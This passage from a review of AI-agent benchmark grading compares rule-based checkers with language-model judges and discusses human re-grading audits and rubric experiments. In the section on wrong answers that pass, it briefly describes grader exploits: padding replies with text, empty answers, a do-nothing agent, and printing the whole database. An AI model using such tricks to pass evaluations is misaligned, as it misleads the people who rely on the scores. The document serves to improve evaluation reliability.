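| Language | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Symbols | α, β | a, b |

Some of these pairs are equal by any standard, but others are equal only by a lenient one. 85.71 is a rounded value of 600/7, and 18.8 without a degree sign could be in radians, so a strict examiner might fail both. The 38.5% therefore depends partly on how lenient the two models were. Xin's rewrites avoid this problem.

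A strict checker can look worse than it is when it is scored against the verdicts of a lenient model. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers, across many subjects, that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct. Rules based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, while a small language model that Ma and colleagues had trained as a judge accepted 78.7%. The rules did worst on lists and free text. Many of their rejections were clearly mistakes. They rejected "4.9 N·m" against a reference of 4.9 J, although a newton-metre of work is a joule, and they rejected a full sentence containing the right two pressures because the reference listed only the numbers.

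The comparison favours the trained judge, though, because Gemini had also labelled that judge's training data. A judge that had learned to repeat Gemini's mistakes would score well on this test. The test also cannot be used to estimate f, because Gemini had accepted every answer in the sample.

Huang and colleagues took their general science questions from the collection that Ma and colleagues had built. Both groups tested Math-Verify, but Huang and colleagues found a recall of 47%, while Ma and colleagues found 22%. The two tests used different models to write the answers and different models to label them. Either difference could account for much of the gap, so it would be unwise to quote one of these numbers as the recall of rule-based graders on science questions.

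In a fourth test, the answers counted as correct included those accepted by the grader under study. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a physics benchmark whose harder half consists of olympiad problems. A rule-based checker with separate rules for nine types of answer grades each part first, and a DeepSeek model judges whatever the rules reject. In 6,720 gradings of answers from Qwen3-8B, the rules accepted 739, and the judge accepted another 1,753 of the remaining 5,981. The rules had thus found 29.65% of the answers accepted by either stage. Adding the judge raised the share of accepted answers from 11% to 37%.

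Chen and colleagues count every answer accepted by either stage as correct. Their reported precision of 1 for the rules is therefore an assumption, and the rules' recall of 29.65% depends on the judge making no false acceptances. If the judge accepted every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, about 1,280 of its 1,753 acceptances would be correct, and the rules' recall would be 37%. If it accepted 20% of the wrong ones, recall would be 51%. The sample is also unusual because Chen and colleagues kept only olympiad problems on which Qwen3-8B had never got every part right in eight attempts. Selecting problems by recorded failure may have favoured those whose answers are hard to grade.

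The two stages agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice and true-or-false answers. The answers that only the judge accepted were mostly equations, intervals, numbers, multi-part answers and short phrases, including rearranged formulas and alternative names for the same constant.

### How equivalence judges err

Language-model judges accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

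With those rates, an agent that is right 60% of the time would score about 54% under the rules and 64% under the judge. The judge's score is closer to the truth only because the wrong answers it accepts partly offset the correct answers it rejects. A true gap of 10 points between two agents would shrink to 9 points under the rules and 5 under the judge.

Other judges have very different error rates. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges lean towards accepting, partly because most of the answers on which graders disagreed turned out to be wrong. But they also describe AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easy to spot. GPT-4o's close agreement with two people suggests that a capable model can judge short answers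 well when it has the reference answer. Benchmarks in late 2026 can use much stronger judges than any in these tests, so the f of 33.6% shows that f can be this high but is a poor forecast for a current model.

A judge's error rates also depend on its instructions. Chen and colleagues tell their judge to allow a difference of about 2% on questions that call for an estimate, to accept "differential gravitational pull from the companion" as another name for tidal forces, and to reject related but different concepts, such as radiation pressure. Each such allowance recovers some correct answers but risks passing some wrong ones. The 2% allowance also requires the judge to decide which questions call for an estimate.

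Gupta and Joshi report that general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy as judges on hard cases, compared with 8 for the best systems. Some judges also accept an empty answer under certain conditions. Because of problems like this, Chen and colleagues use only their rules, not the judge, when they train models.

### Rules first, then a model

Many graders combine the two by running the rules first and calling a model only for the answers they reject. If s₁ and f₁ are the pass rates of the rules, and s₂ and f₂ are the judge's pass rates on the answers that reach it, the combined rates are

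s = s₁ + (1 − s₁)·s₂

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)·f₂

Applying the first equation to the MATH-500 figures, the design raises s from 0.90 to 0.98, assuming that the judge does as well on rejected answers as on all answers. The design also keeps a weak judge from rejecting simple correct answers. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used alone accepted only 78% of correct answers, because small models sometimes overthink an obvious match and reject it. Applying rules first raised the figure to 98%.

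The second equation shows that when the rules accept no wrong answers, f for the whole grader equals the judge's f, because every wrong answer goes on to the judge. Running the rules first therefore does not reduce the judge's false positives. On MATH-500, adding the judge would raise f from zero to 0.336, and an agent that is right 60% of the time would score 72%.

Adding a judge therefore widens s − f only if the judge recovers a larger share of all correct answers than the share of all wrong answers it lets through. When rules already pass 90% of correct answers, as on MATH-500, a judge that accepted more than about 10% of wrong answers would do net harm even if it recovered every correct one. A judge can help more when rules pass only 47%, as Math-Verify did on general science. If it recovered every correct answer there, it could accept up to about half of the wrong ones before doing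 net harm.

Answers that reach the second stage are harder to grade than average. On one mathematics set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 95% of all correct answers but only 43% of those the rules had rejected. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to s₂, and benchmark developers who use this design need to test their judge on rejected answers.

Huang and colleagues measured several combinations on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their four mathematics sets. The last two columns convert each combination's precision and recall into counts for a batch with 1,000 correct answers.

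| Grader | Precision | Recall | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.988 | 0.877 | 877 | 11 |
| Rules, then a general 1.5B model | 0.954 | 0.903 | 903 | 44 |
| Rules, then the General-Reasoner judge | 0.980 | 0.976 | 976 | 20 |
| Rules, then xVerify-3B | 0.989 | 0.958 | 958 | 11 |

The general model added 26 correct answers and 33 wrong ones. The judge from *General-Reasoner*, which is the same size but trained for the task, added 99 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. xVerify-3B, a larger trained judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, added 81 correct answers and almost no wrong ones. These counts treat GPT-4o's labels as correct, so a few wrong labels could change the smallest counts. But the judges differ enough that "rules plus a model" doesn't fully describe a grader.

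Adding a second stage still leaves some errors in place. An off-by-one count above 10,000 would pass Xin's cascade because it would never reach the judge. Xu and colleagues' two-stage grader reads only the answer in a marked box, so a correct answer elsewhere in the response doesn't count. A faulty reference answer can also mislead the judge. Xu and colleagues' two labelling models flagged three such references, but only incidentally.

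The first stage saves more when its rules accept more answers. In the olympiad test, 89% of gradings went on to the judge, so the first stage saved little. Xu and colleagues used a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters and report that it added 6% to training time.

### From short answers to research output

Nearly all of these tests use short answers to mathematics and science questions, each with a single reference answer. Gupta and Joshi note that most tasks in the studies they reviewed are mathematical. For agentic tasks, they found audits of graders but no studies that trained models against those graders. Most of the models that wrote the answers in these tests were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and today's agents may phrase their answers differently.

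Equivalence is also easier to define in these tests than in research. An angle of 45° equals π/4 radians whatever method the model used to find it. In research, two analysts can get different numbers because each chose a different standard method, and no conversion makes those numbers equal. A judge that accepts both is making a scientific judgement as well as comparing expressions.

The fall in recall between mathematics and general science suggests that string matching will do worse still on agents' findings, which contain more words and more specialist names, though none of these tests measured this. For judges, even the direction of the change is uncertain. A model that knows too little about a field might pass a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary, or fail a correct one that uses an unfamiliar synonym. Xin's method of obtaining certain verdicts has no obvious counterpart here,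 because few rewrites of a research finding are guaranteed to preserve its meaning. Estimating s and f for this kind of answer requires subject experts to read the agents' answers.

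## Audits in which people re-graded agents' answers

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine and asks questions about the paper's results. At the hardest level, the agent must install the software libraries, run the code, and find the answers in the output and figures. A team at Princeton University runs the benchmark on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In December 2025, the team re-graded some of one agent's rejected answers by hand, and the agent's score rose from 78% to 95%.

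### CORE-Bench

In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the HAL team reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and got 78%. The benchmark's automatic grader produced both scores, so the increase came from the scaffold. The score then rose to 95%, almost entirely through re-grading after Carlini pointed out several faults in the grader.

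One fault lay in the tolerance for numerical answers. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of one more run. For three results with mean m and standard deviation d, the standard formula is

m ± 4.30 × d × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5d

The interval allows for chance variation between runs, but when code gives the same result every time, d is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. If all three manual runs gave 0.8134, an agent that reported 0.81340001 would fail. The team found that the grader had penalised such tiny floating-point differences.

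A small minimum tolerance would have prevented these failures. With only three runs, the formula can also produce an interval wide enough to accept wrong answers. For example, results of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 give an interval from 0.72 to 0.92, which would include a wrong answer of 0.75. The team does not report checking for wrong answers that were marked correct.

Other tasks were underspecified, and the grader rejected valid interpretations of them. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct technique slightly different from the one the team expected. The team read the answers to eight affected tasks and marked all eight correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

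These counts don't quite add up. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the agent at 77.78%, or 95.5% with manual validation. Its scores come in steps of 2.22 points, which implies 45 tasks, so the agent originally passed 35. After the team removed one task, 95.5% corresponds to 42 of 44, which fits its statement that the agent fails only two tasks. But adding the eight to the original 35 gives 43. The difference would be explained if the agent had originally passed the removed task, or if one of the eight had already counted as a pass. It's unclear from the published figures which happened.

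The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. Re-grading added 18 points if the removed task was a pass, or 16 if it was a failure, since removing a failure would itself have raised the score by about 2 points. Either way, seven or eight of the ten answers that the automatic grader had failed were correct. When the team designed the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, so there were too few correct answers for such grading errors to be noticed easily.

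Re-grading only one agent also makes it harder to compare with the others. The leaderboard shows a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, at 95.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code is second, with 62.2% from the automatic grader. These scores are 33 points apart, but the gap is less than 16 points when the automatic grader scores both agents. Some of the second agent's 17 failures may also be correct answers.

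### An audit of 41 questions about documents

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, audited a grader more systematically. The benchmark has 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. Sánchez tested six models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu, Alibaba, Google and Meta. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection. Excluding a few incomplete runs, there were 1,468 scored trials.

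The grader was a containment matcher. It passed a numerical answer if any number in it was close enough to the reference, allowing for scales such as thousands and millions. Sánchez found that it often rejected correct answers written in forms that nobody had listed. It did not match a date in figures with the same date in words, "$8.4M" with "$8.4 million", or a company's stock ticker with its legal name. When Sánchez added only these missing equivalences, 46 trials (about 3% of the total) on 10 questions changed from wrong to right, and none changed from right to wrong.

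The extended matcher could not have changed any mark from correct to incorrect, because it accepts everything the original accepted, plus some further forms. Any wrong answer that passed the original therefore still passes. For example, an answer that mentions several figures might pass because one of them happens to be near the reference, and adding date formats doesn't prevent that. Each new equivalence can also let in more wrong answers. If the matcher treats a ticker as equal to a company's legal name, it may accept the parent company when the question asked which subsidiary issued a bond. For these reasons, Sánchez uses the 46 changes as a sign of where to look and does not correct the scores with them.

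To find answers wrongly passed as well as wrongly failed, Sánchez read 84 different answers without knowing which model wrote them, which documents the model had, or what the matcher had decided. The sample, drawn under a plan Sánchez had fixed beforehand, included 25 passes and 14 failures on which a separate automated re-grading agreed with the matcher. Sánchez agreed with all 39 verdicts. But the 25 passes came from a pool of 748, and Sánchez calculates that finding no error among 25 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 13%. At that rate, nearly 100 of the 748 would have been wrongly passed, more than the 46 trials that the added equivalences recovered.

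The sample also included 34 answers that the matcher had failed and the automated re-grading had passed. Sánchez judged that 4 of them, or 12%, should not have passed. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. Sánchez notes that the re-grading was too lenient in all four cases, but no other kind of error was possible in this group, because it contained only answers that the re-grading had upgraded. The result does show that an automated grader used to re-check rejected answers can pass some wrong ones, which the final score then counts as successes.

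The reference answer to one question required a component that the question never asked for. Across all models and conditions, the matcher passed 12 of 36 trials on this question, all from three of the six labs, whose models happened to include the extra component. Correcting the requirement added passes for only three labs. One question can change a model's score in either condition by up to 2.4 points, and the six models were only 6.5 points apart when given just the relevant documents. On this question, the grader's s, the share of correct answers that pass, differed between models for reasons unrelated to their ability.

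Sánchez was the study's only author and only human reviewer, and no second person has yet confirmed the results. Blind review prevents a reviewer from favouring one lab, but the reviewer can still misread a question in the same way as the person who wrote the answer key.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues illustrates how much a second reviewer can matter. Physics PhD students examined 250 rejected answers from four benchmarks and decided whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault. Two people reviewed 196 of the answers, and they disagreed on 56, or 29%. In 34 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, so both cleared the model. In the other 22, only one reviewer blamed the model. A third review settled every disagreement.

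The final tally attributes only 12 of the 250 rejections to the model, so at least 10 of the 22 disputes must have been decided in the model's favour. Even if all 22 had gone against it, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 cases, and the benchmark or its grader in the other 86%. The disagreements therefore don't change the main finding. However, the reviewers all saw an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have led two reviewers to make the same mistake.

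### Removing questions and re-grading answers

An audit can raise a score by accepting answers that the grader rejected or by removing faulty questions from the total. Only accepting a rejected answer shows that the agent succeeded, because the result on a faulty question is uninformative.

Sánchez separates the effect of removing faulty questions from the effect of re-grading. Two of the 41 questions conflicted with their own source documents, and removing them changed one of the study's main results. Over all 41 questions, burying the evidence caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy for four of the six models. Over the remaining 39, the drop was significant for only two, and a third model was exactly on the boundary. Both results used the original matcher, so re-grading did not cause the change. Two alternative ways of grading the 39 questions also showed a significant drop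 for two of the six models.

Other findings were more sensitive to grading. When evidence was buried, models had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 in 72% of the answers that the original matcher marked wrong. A provisional automated re-grading reduced this share to about 50% because it reclassified many confident answers as correct.

Ansari and colleagues report how many questions they removed and how many answers they re-graded, so the same separation is possible for their audit. The table applies their counts for GPT-5.6-Sol and the HAL team's counts for Opus 4.5 in two steps. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. The CORE-Bench row assumes that the removed task had been graded as a failure.

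| Benchmark | Recorded passes | After removing faulty questions | After re-grading as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 35 of 45 (78%) | 35 of 44 (80%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 of 100 (26%) | 26 of 74 (35%) | 74 of 74 (100%) |
| PHYBench | 44 of 100 (44%) | 44 of 87 (51%) | 84 of 87 (97%) |
| UGPhysics | 78 of 100 (78%) | 78 of 82 (95%) | 81 of 82 (99%) |
| HLE-Physics | 104 of 202 (51%) | 104 of 116 (90%) | 108 of 116 (93%) |

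These counts come from the audit and differ from the benchmarks' published scores. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, for instance, the model had up to five attempts at each question. Even so, the benchmarks clearly had different problems. PRISM-Physics and PHYBench use rule-based graders, and most of their gains came from re-grading. In one PRISM-Physics question about a diver, the grader gave no credit for a set of formulas that a reviewer called identical to the reference. On UGPhysics, which adds a language-model judge to its rules, and on HLE-Physics, most of the gain came from removing questions.

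The split between the middle and last columns is less certain than the total. If both the question and the grader were at fault, the reviewers had to blame the question, which removed that question. Their disagreements show that they also often had trouble telling the two faults apart.

### Wrong answers that pass

Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in both directions, and several of the largest they found favoured the agents. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on their own experience, known faults, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that have won conference awards. Its three parts cover whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether a positive grade means success, and whether the benchmark's creators report its weaknesses. Each item earns one point or none. The items on string matching cover whether the grader allows for equivalent expressions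 and extra words, and whether an agent could pass by guessing. Those on language-model judges require evidence that the judge is accurate and consistent and agrees with people.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. They found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten.

One of the ten was WebArena, which tests agents on websites and grades some of their replies as text. Zhu and colleagues say in their introduction that faults in its string matching overstate performance by 5.2%, but their detailed results give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and two causes. The string matcher ignores irrelevant text around the right answer, so an agent can pass by including a lot of text. A language-model judge also accepts an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

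The effect was much larger on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored. On another 2%, the grader checks for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes those tasks too.

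Tests like these are easy to run because no expert has to read the answers. An agent that does nothing has not done the research, so any pass it receives is a false positive, and as with Xin's rewrites, nobody has to confirm the error. But a do-nothing agent reveals only the crudest false positives. It can't show whether a grader would accept a plausible finding that names the wrong gene.

To check for false negatives, Anthropic recommends writing a solution that is known to work and confirming that it passes every grader. A pass shows that the task is solvable, but the check covers only one way of expressing the answer, usually the author's own. CORE-Bench could have passed this check and still rejected the different techniques that Opus 4.5 used.

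Some faults appear only after a benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web-browsing section, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. The dead web address in CORE-Bench is a similar case.

### Faulty tests and faulty answer keys

Software benchmarks usually run hidden tests on an agent's code instead of comparing text, but these tests can be as strict about formatting as a string matcher. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from real changes to software projects. One task asked for code that writes table-of-contents entries in a plain-text format. The prompt specified the exact spacing and showed entries that began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

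This was one of many faulty tasks. An automated filter examined the prompts, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged it before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Only the automated filter checked the other 445 tasks, so some of those may be broken too.

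OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures are the benchmark's fault. But its audit also counted tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, a flaw that makes models look better than they are. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

In theoretical physics, a correct answer can be marked wrong because the expert's own solution contains a mistake. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a final score of 49 out of 50, but the team at first thought it had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts about these, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them,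 Astra's answers to these problems were all found to be right.

Even a perfect equivalence judge would have produced these false negatives, because Astra's answers differed from the reference answers. The errors came to light because someone asked the experts to check their work when the model disagreed with the key. Such checks become more worthwhile as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time and an answer key is right 95% of the time, a disagreement between them is more likely to come from an error in the key.

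Chandra and colleagues do not say how many reference answers they corrected, though each one is worth two points. They would have missed any error that Astra shared with an expert, because nothing would have prompted them to check it. However, their corrected key applies to every model, whereas the HAL team re-graded one agent.

Chandra and colleagues also tried to prevent disputes over how an answer is written. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, with different symbols, and the researchers thought a language-model judge would add errors. They therefore gave each quantity in a problem a numerical value, including some that don't affect the answer, and asked for a number. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The final version supplies all the constants and asks for two rates in a set order,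 in electronvolts and in scientific notation. An automated analysis of the answers still found two prompts that didn't specify a convention, and the answer key now accepts every convention the models used.

### Breaking a format that the task never stated

Zhu and colleagues are clearly right to count some breaches of a stated format as real failures. If an agent gives the two axion rates in the wrong order, a reader who follows the instructions will mistake each for the other, so the answer is wrong in substance. If another program needs dates in a certain form, an agent that writes them differently has not done what the user asked.

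The argument doesn't cover most of the false negatives in these audits. Sánchez told the models to return an answer, a confidence score and a list of files in a set layout, but the layout didn't specify how to write a date or a sum of money. On CORE-Bench, no formatting instruction could have prevented the floating-point differences, since an agent can't know the last digits that the team's computers produced. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent failed because it followed the stated format. Anthropic also mentions a Terminal-Bench task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location.

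Unstated scientific conventions are harder to deal with than unstated layouts. In one problem from the physics benchmark CritPt, agents had to find the lowest energy of a magnetic model, but the prompt didn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use. According to Ansari and colleagues, the two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four. As with "layer 10, head 7", a grader can't tell from the final number alone whether the agent used the other definition or made a mistake. The auditors fixed the problem by adding the full energy formula to the question.

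Chandra and colleagues accepted both values for their two ambiguous prompts. This avoids rewriting the question, but an agent that makes an error while using one convention could get the other convention's value and be marked correct. An agent that uses a third legitimate convention, which no earlier model chose, will still fail.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues tell benchmark authors to state the required format. They cite the developers of Math-Verify, who found that graders' unstated assumptions about format had lowered scores by 5.3%. An auditor who re-grades an answer should therefore first check whether the prompt specified a format. If it didn't, rejecting the answer for its format is the benchmark's error. Anthropic proposes a useful standard for the remaining cases: a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer.

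### Re-checking only the failures

Auditors have good reason to start with rejected answers, because Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only answers that the original graders had rejected, and on two of those four, only questions the model had failed five times. This method finds faults efficiently but is a poor way to estimate a model's true score, because it corrects right answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked right.

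If reviewers find every correct answer among the failures, s rises to 1 and the observed score, s·p + f·(1 − p), becomes

p + f·(1 − p)

This is never below the true share p, and it is above p whenever the grader passes any wrong answers. Suppose p = 0.60, s = 0.90 and f = 0.15. The original score is 0.54 + 0.06 = 60%, which equals p because the two kinds of error cancel. After a flawless review of the failures, the score is 0.60 + 0.06 = 66%, which is 6 points too high.

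Reviewers who make mistakes raise the score even more. If they check only the answers marked wrong, they can only change grades from wrong to right, so even a reviewer who passed answers at random would raise the score.

On those four physics benchmarks, nobody reviewed the 252 questions on which the original graders had accepted an answer. If 5% of those answers were wrong, the graders missed about 13 errors, more than the 12 that the reviewers attributed to the model among the rejected answers. The false-positive rate may well be lower, especially on benchmarks with strict rule-based graders, but the audit didn't measure it.

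Faulty questions cause the same problem. One PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance or timing data. The keyed answer was 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient, the grader marked this wrong, and the auditors removed the question. If the model had guessed 33 nanoseconds, it would have passed, no auditor would have seen the question, and the question would have stayed in the total as a success. Removing faulty questions only from the failures therefore raises the score, even if the passed questions are faulty at the same rate.

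A sample of the passes would correct for this. The sample needs to be fairly large, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n when reviewers find no errors among n answers. Checking 150 passes without finding an error would put the false-positive share of passes below about 2%, whereas Sánchez's 25 could rule out only rates above roughly 13%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided the bias in its *Research Update* (2025) by drawing one run at random for each coding task. It judged by hand whether a project could adopt the agent's code without substantial extra work, then compared these judgements with the scores from automated tests. A random draw includes passes as well as failures, so the comparison can reveal errors of both kinds. On CORE-Bench Hard, a complete check would have meant reading another 35 answers.

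## Experiments that vary the rubric or the grader

Besides auditing existing grades, researchers can grade the same answers again and change one thing at a time: the run, the grading model, part of the rubric, or the whole rubric. They can then tell what caused any change in the scores. Most of these experiments used code, examination answers or short texts rather than research agents' reports, so the results may not fully apply to such reports.

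### The same rubric and the same model

The simplest experiment repeats the grading with nothing changed. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains 284 tasks for coding agents. Of these, 124 are small research tasks in which the agent explores and runs a large software project to answer a question about how it behaves. An answer passes only if it meets every yes-or-no criterion in its rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers five times each. Its five verdicts were identical on 99.2% of the 510 criteria, or all but about four.

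Under this strict pass rule, even rare changes of verdict can affect a few final grades. The questions have 10.5 criteria on average, so if each criterion had an independent 0.8% chance of being unstable, about 8% of answers would contain at least one unstable criterion. An unstable criterion would change the final grade only if the answer met all the other criteria.

Repeated grading was also stable in *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit PowerPoint presentations. But repeated runs give the grading model the same text each time, so they measure only random variation in the model's output, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains. They do not measure the effect of rewording the grading instructions.

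Repetition also can't show whether two equivalent answers get the same grade. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where equivalent answers got different grades. Four agents fixed a fault in Django, a web framework, with patches (sets of code changes) that had the same effect on one setting and changed nothing else. The judge gave three patches 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. It graded each patch once, so chance or a small difference in the text could explain the gap.

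### The same rubric and different models

Changing the grading model has a much larger effect than repeating the run. In a second test, Raghavendra and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 1,306 criterion-level judgements of coding agents' work. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, 0.75 and 0.84 for the three pairs of models. If the models pass about half the criteria, a kappa of 0.74 means they disagree on 13% of them. Two such models grading an answer on ten criteria would disagree on at least one criterion about three-quarters of the time, or less often if their disagreements cluster in a few difficult answers.

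People and three models graded another 200 criteria. Kappa with the human grades was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, so Raghavendra and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as the benchmark's judge. Two of these models are older versions of the ones in the other comparison, and the third is an earlier Opus, so the two sets of kappas are for different graders. The people and the models applied the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones.

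Disagreements over criteria can change the overall score considerably. In *RubricEval* (2026), three models graded how well one small model's answers followed instructions. When the judges graded a whole checklist at once without explaining their reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they reasoned about each criterion separately, the range narrowed to 62–74%. In *PPT-Eval*, replacing one judge with another changed scores by 0.1 on average, and by more than that for over a fifth of them.

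Rankings were more stable than scores in two experiments with research agents. In *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), ten agents searched the web and wrote financial research reports in Chinese. Two grading models, each with its own settings, agreed on 85.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.71). One model scored 8.0 points lower on average, but both put 42 of the 45 pairs of agents in the same order. In each of the other three pairs, the two agents scored within about a point of each other under both models.

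In the other experiment, two judges graded three commercial research systems on ResearcherBench, and both ranked Gemini first, OpenAI second and Grok 3 third. But *Autorubric* reports that the gap between Gemini and OpenAI was statistically significant under Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003) and not under Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

Collecting more tasks does not solve this problem. If a benchmark averages k judges over n tasks, the variance of its mean score is roughly

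T/n + J/k

where T is the variance between tasks and J is the variance in how lenient the judges are. The second term doesn't depend on n, which is the main point of *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026). With a thousand more financial tasks, an 8-point difference in leniency would still be about 8 points. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to fix the version of the judge and to compare agents only under the same one.

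### Removing parts of the rubric

The choice of judge hardly mattered in one large experiment. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The configurations were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration then graded all six sets of answers, a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, for a total of 3,456 grades. The blank sheet always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

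For the model-written answers, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular judges scoring particular answers unusually high or low. Six configurations of larger, more expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

These percentages depend on how much the answers differ from one another as well as on the judges. Lin treats each model's response to each question as a separate answer, so the 95.6% includes the difference between easy and hard questions. By contrast, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses are safe, to the judges and another 16.7% to their different reactions to particular responses. Judges of safety have no official answer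 to compare a response with. If most of the responses were also similarly safe, there would be little real variation to outweigh the judges' disagreements.

Lin then tested what the official answer contributes. For 12 of the questions, the six original judges graded the same answers again, first without the criteria and score levels, then also without the official answer. The table gives the ICC, the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. The last column compares the spread between the six writers' scores with the spread under the full rubric, as a median over the questions on which the writers' scores clearly differed.

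| What the judge had besides the question | ICC | Spread between writers |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, score levels and official answer | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer | 0.888 | 114% |
| Nothing | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect on reliability, but removing the official answer as well reduced it sharply. Scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks. The spread held up on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but fell to about a third on questions they could check only against the official answer. The judges' reasoning effort, which had hardly affected their grades before, now made a difference.

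Lin's experiment shows that detailed criteria added little once the judges had an official answer to compare with. Lin also concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Lin never removed the official answer while keeping the criteria, so the criteria might have worked just as well alone. Three of the 12 questions were essays with criteria but no official answer, but they can't settle the matter because the judges gave the six writers nearly the same marks on them in every condition. The judges also graded each answer only once per condition, and no person graded any of the answers.

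If much of a rubric's reliability comes from its reference answer, the rubric can also tie grades to that answer's wording. Judges that stick closely to "layer 9, head 6" would all reject a correct "layer 10, head 7", and their ICC would still be high. Lin's check with the official answers couldn't detect this error because those answers already used the reference's wording. Rewording the official answers and seeing whether they still got full marks would be a better check.

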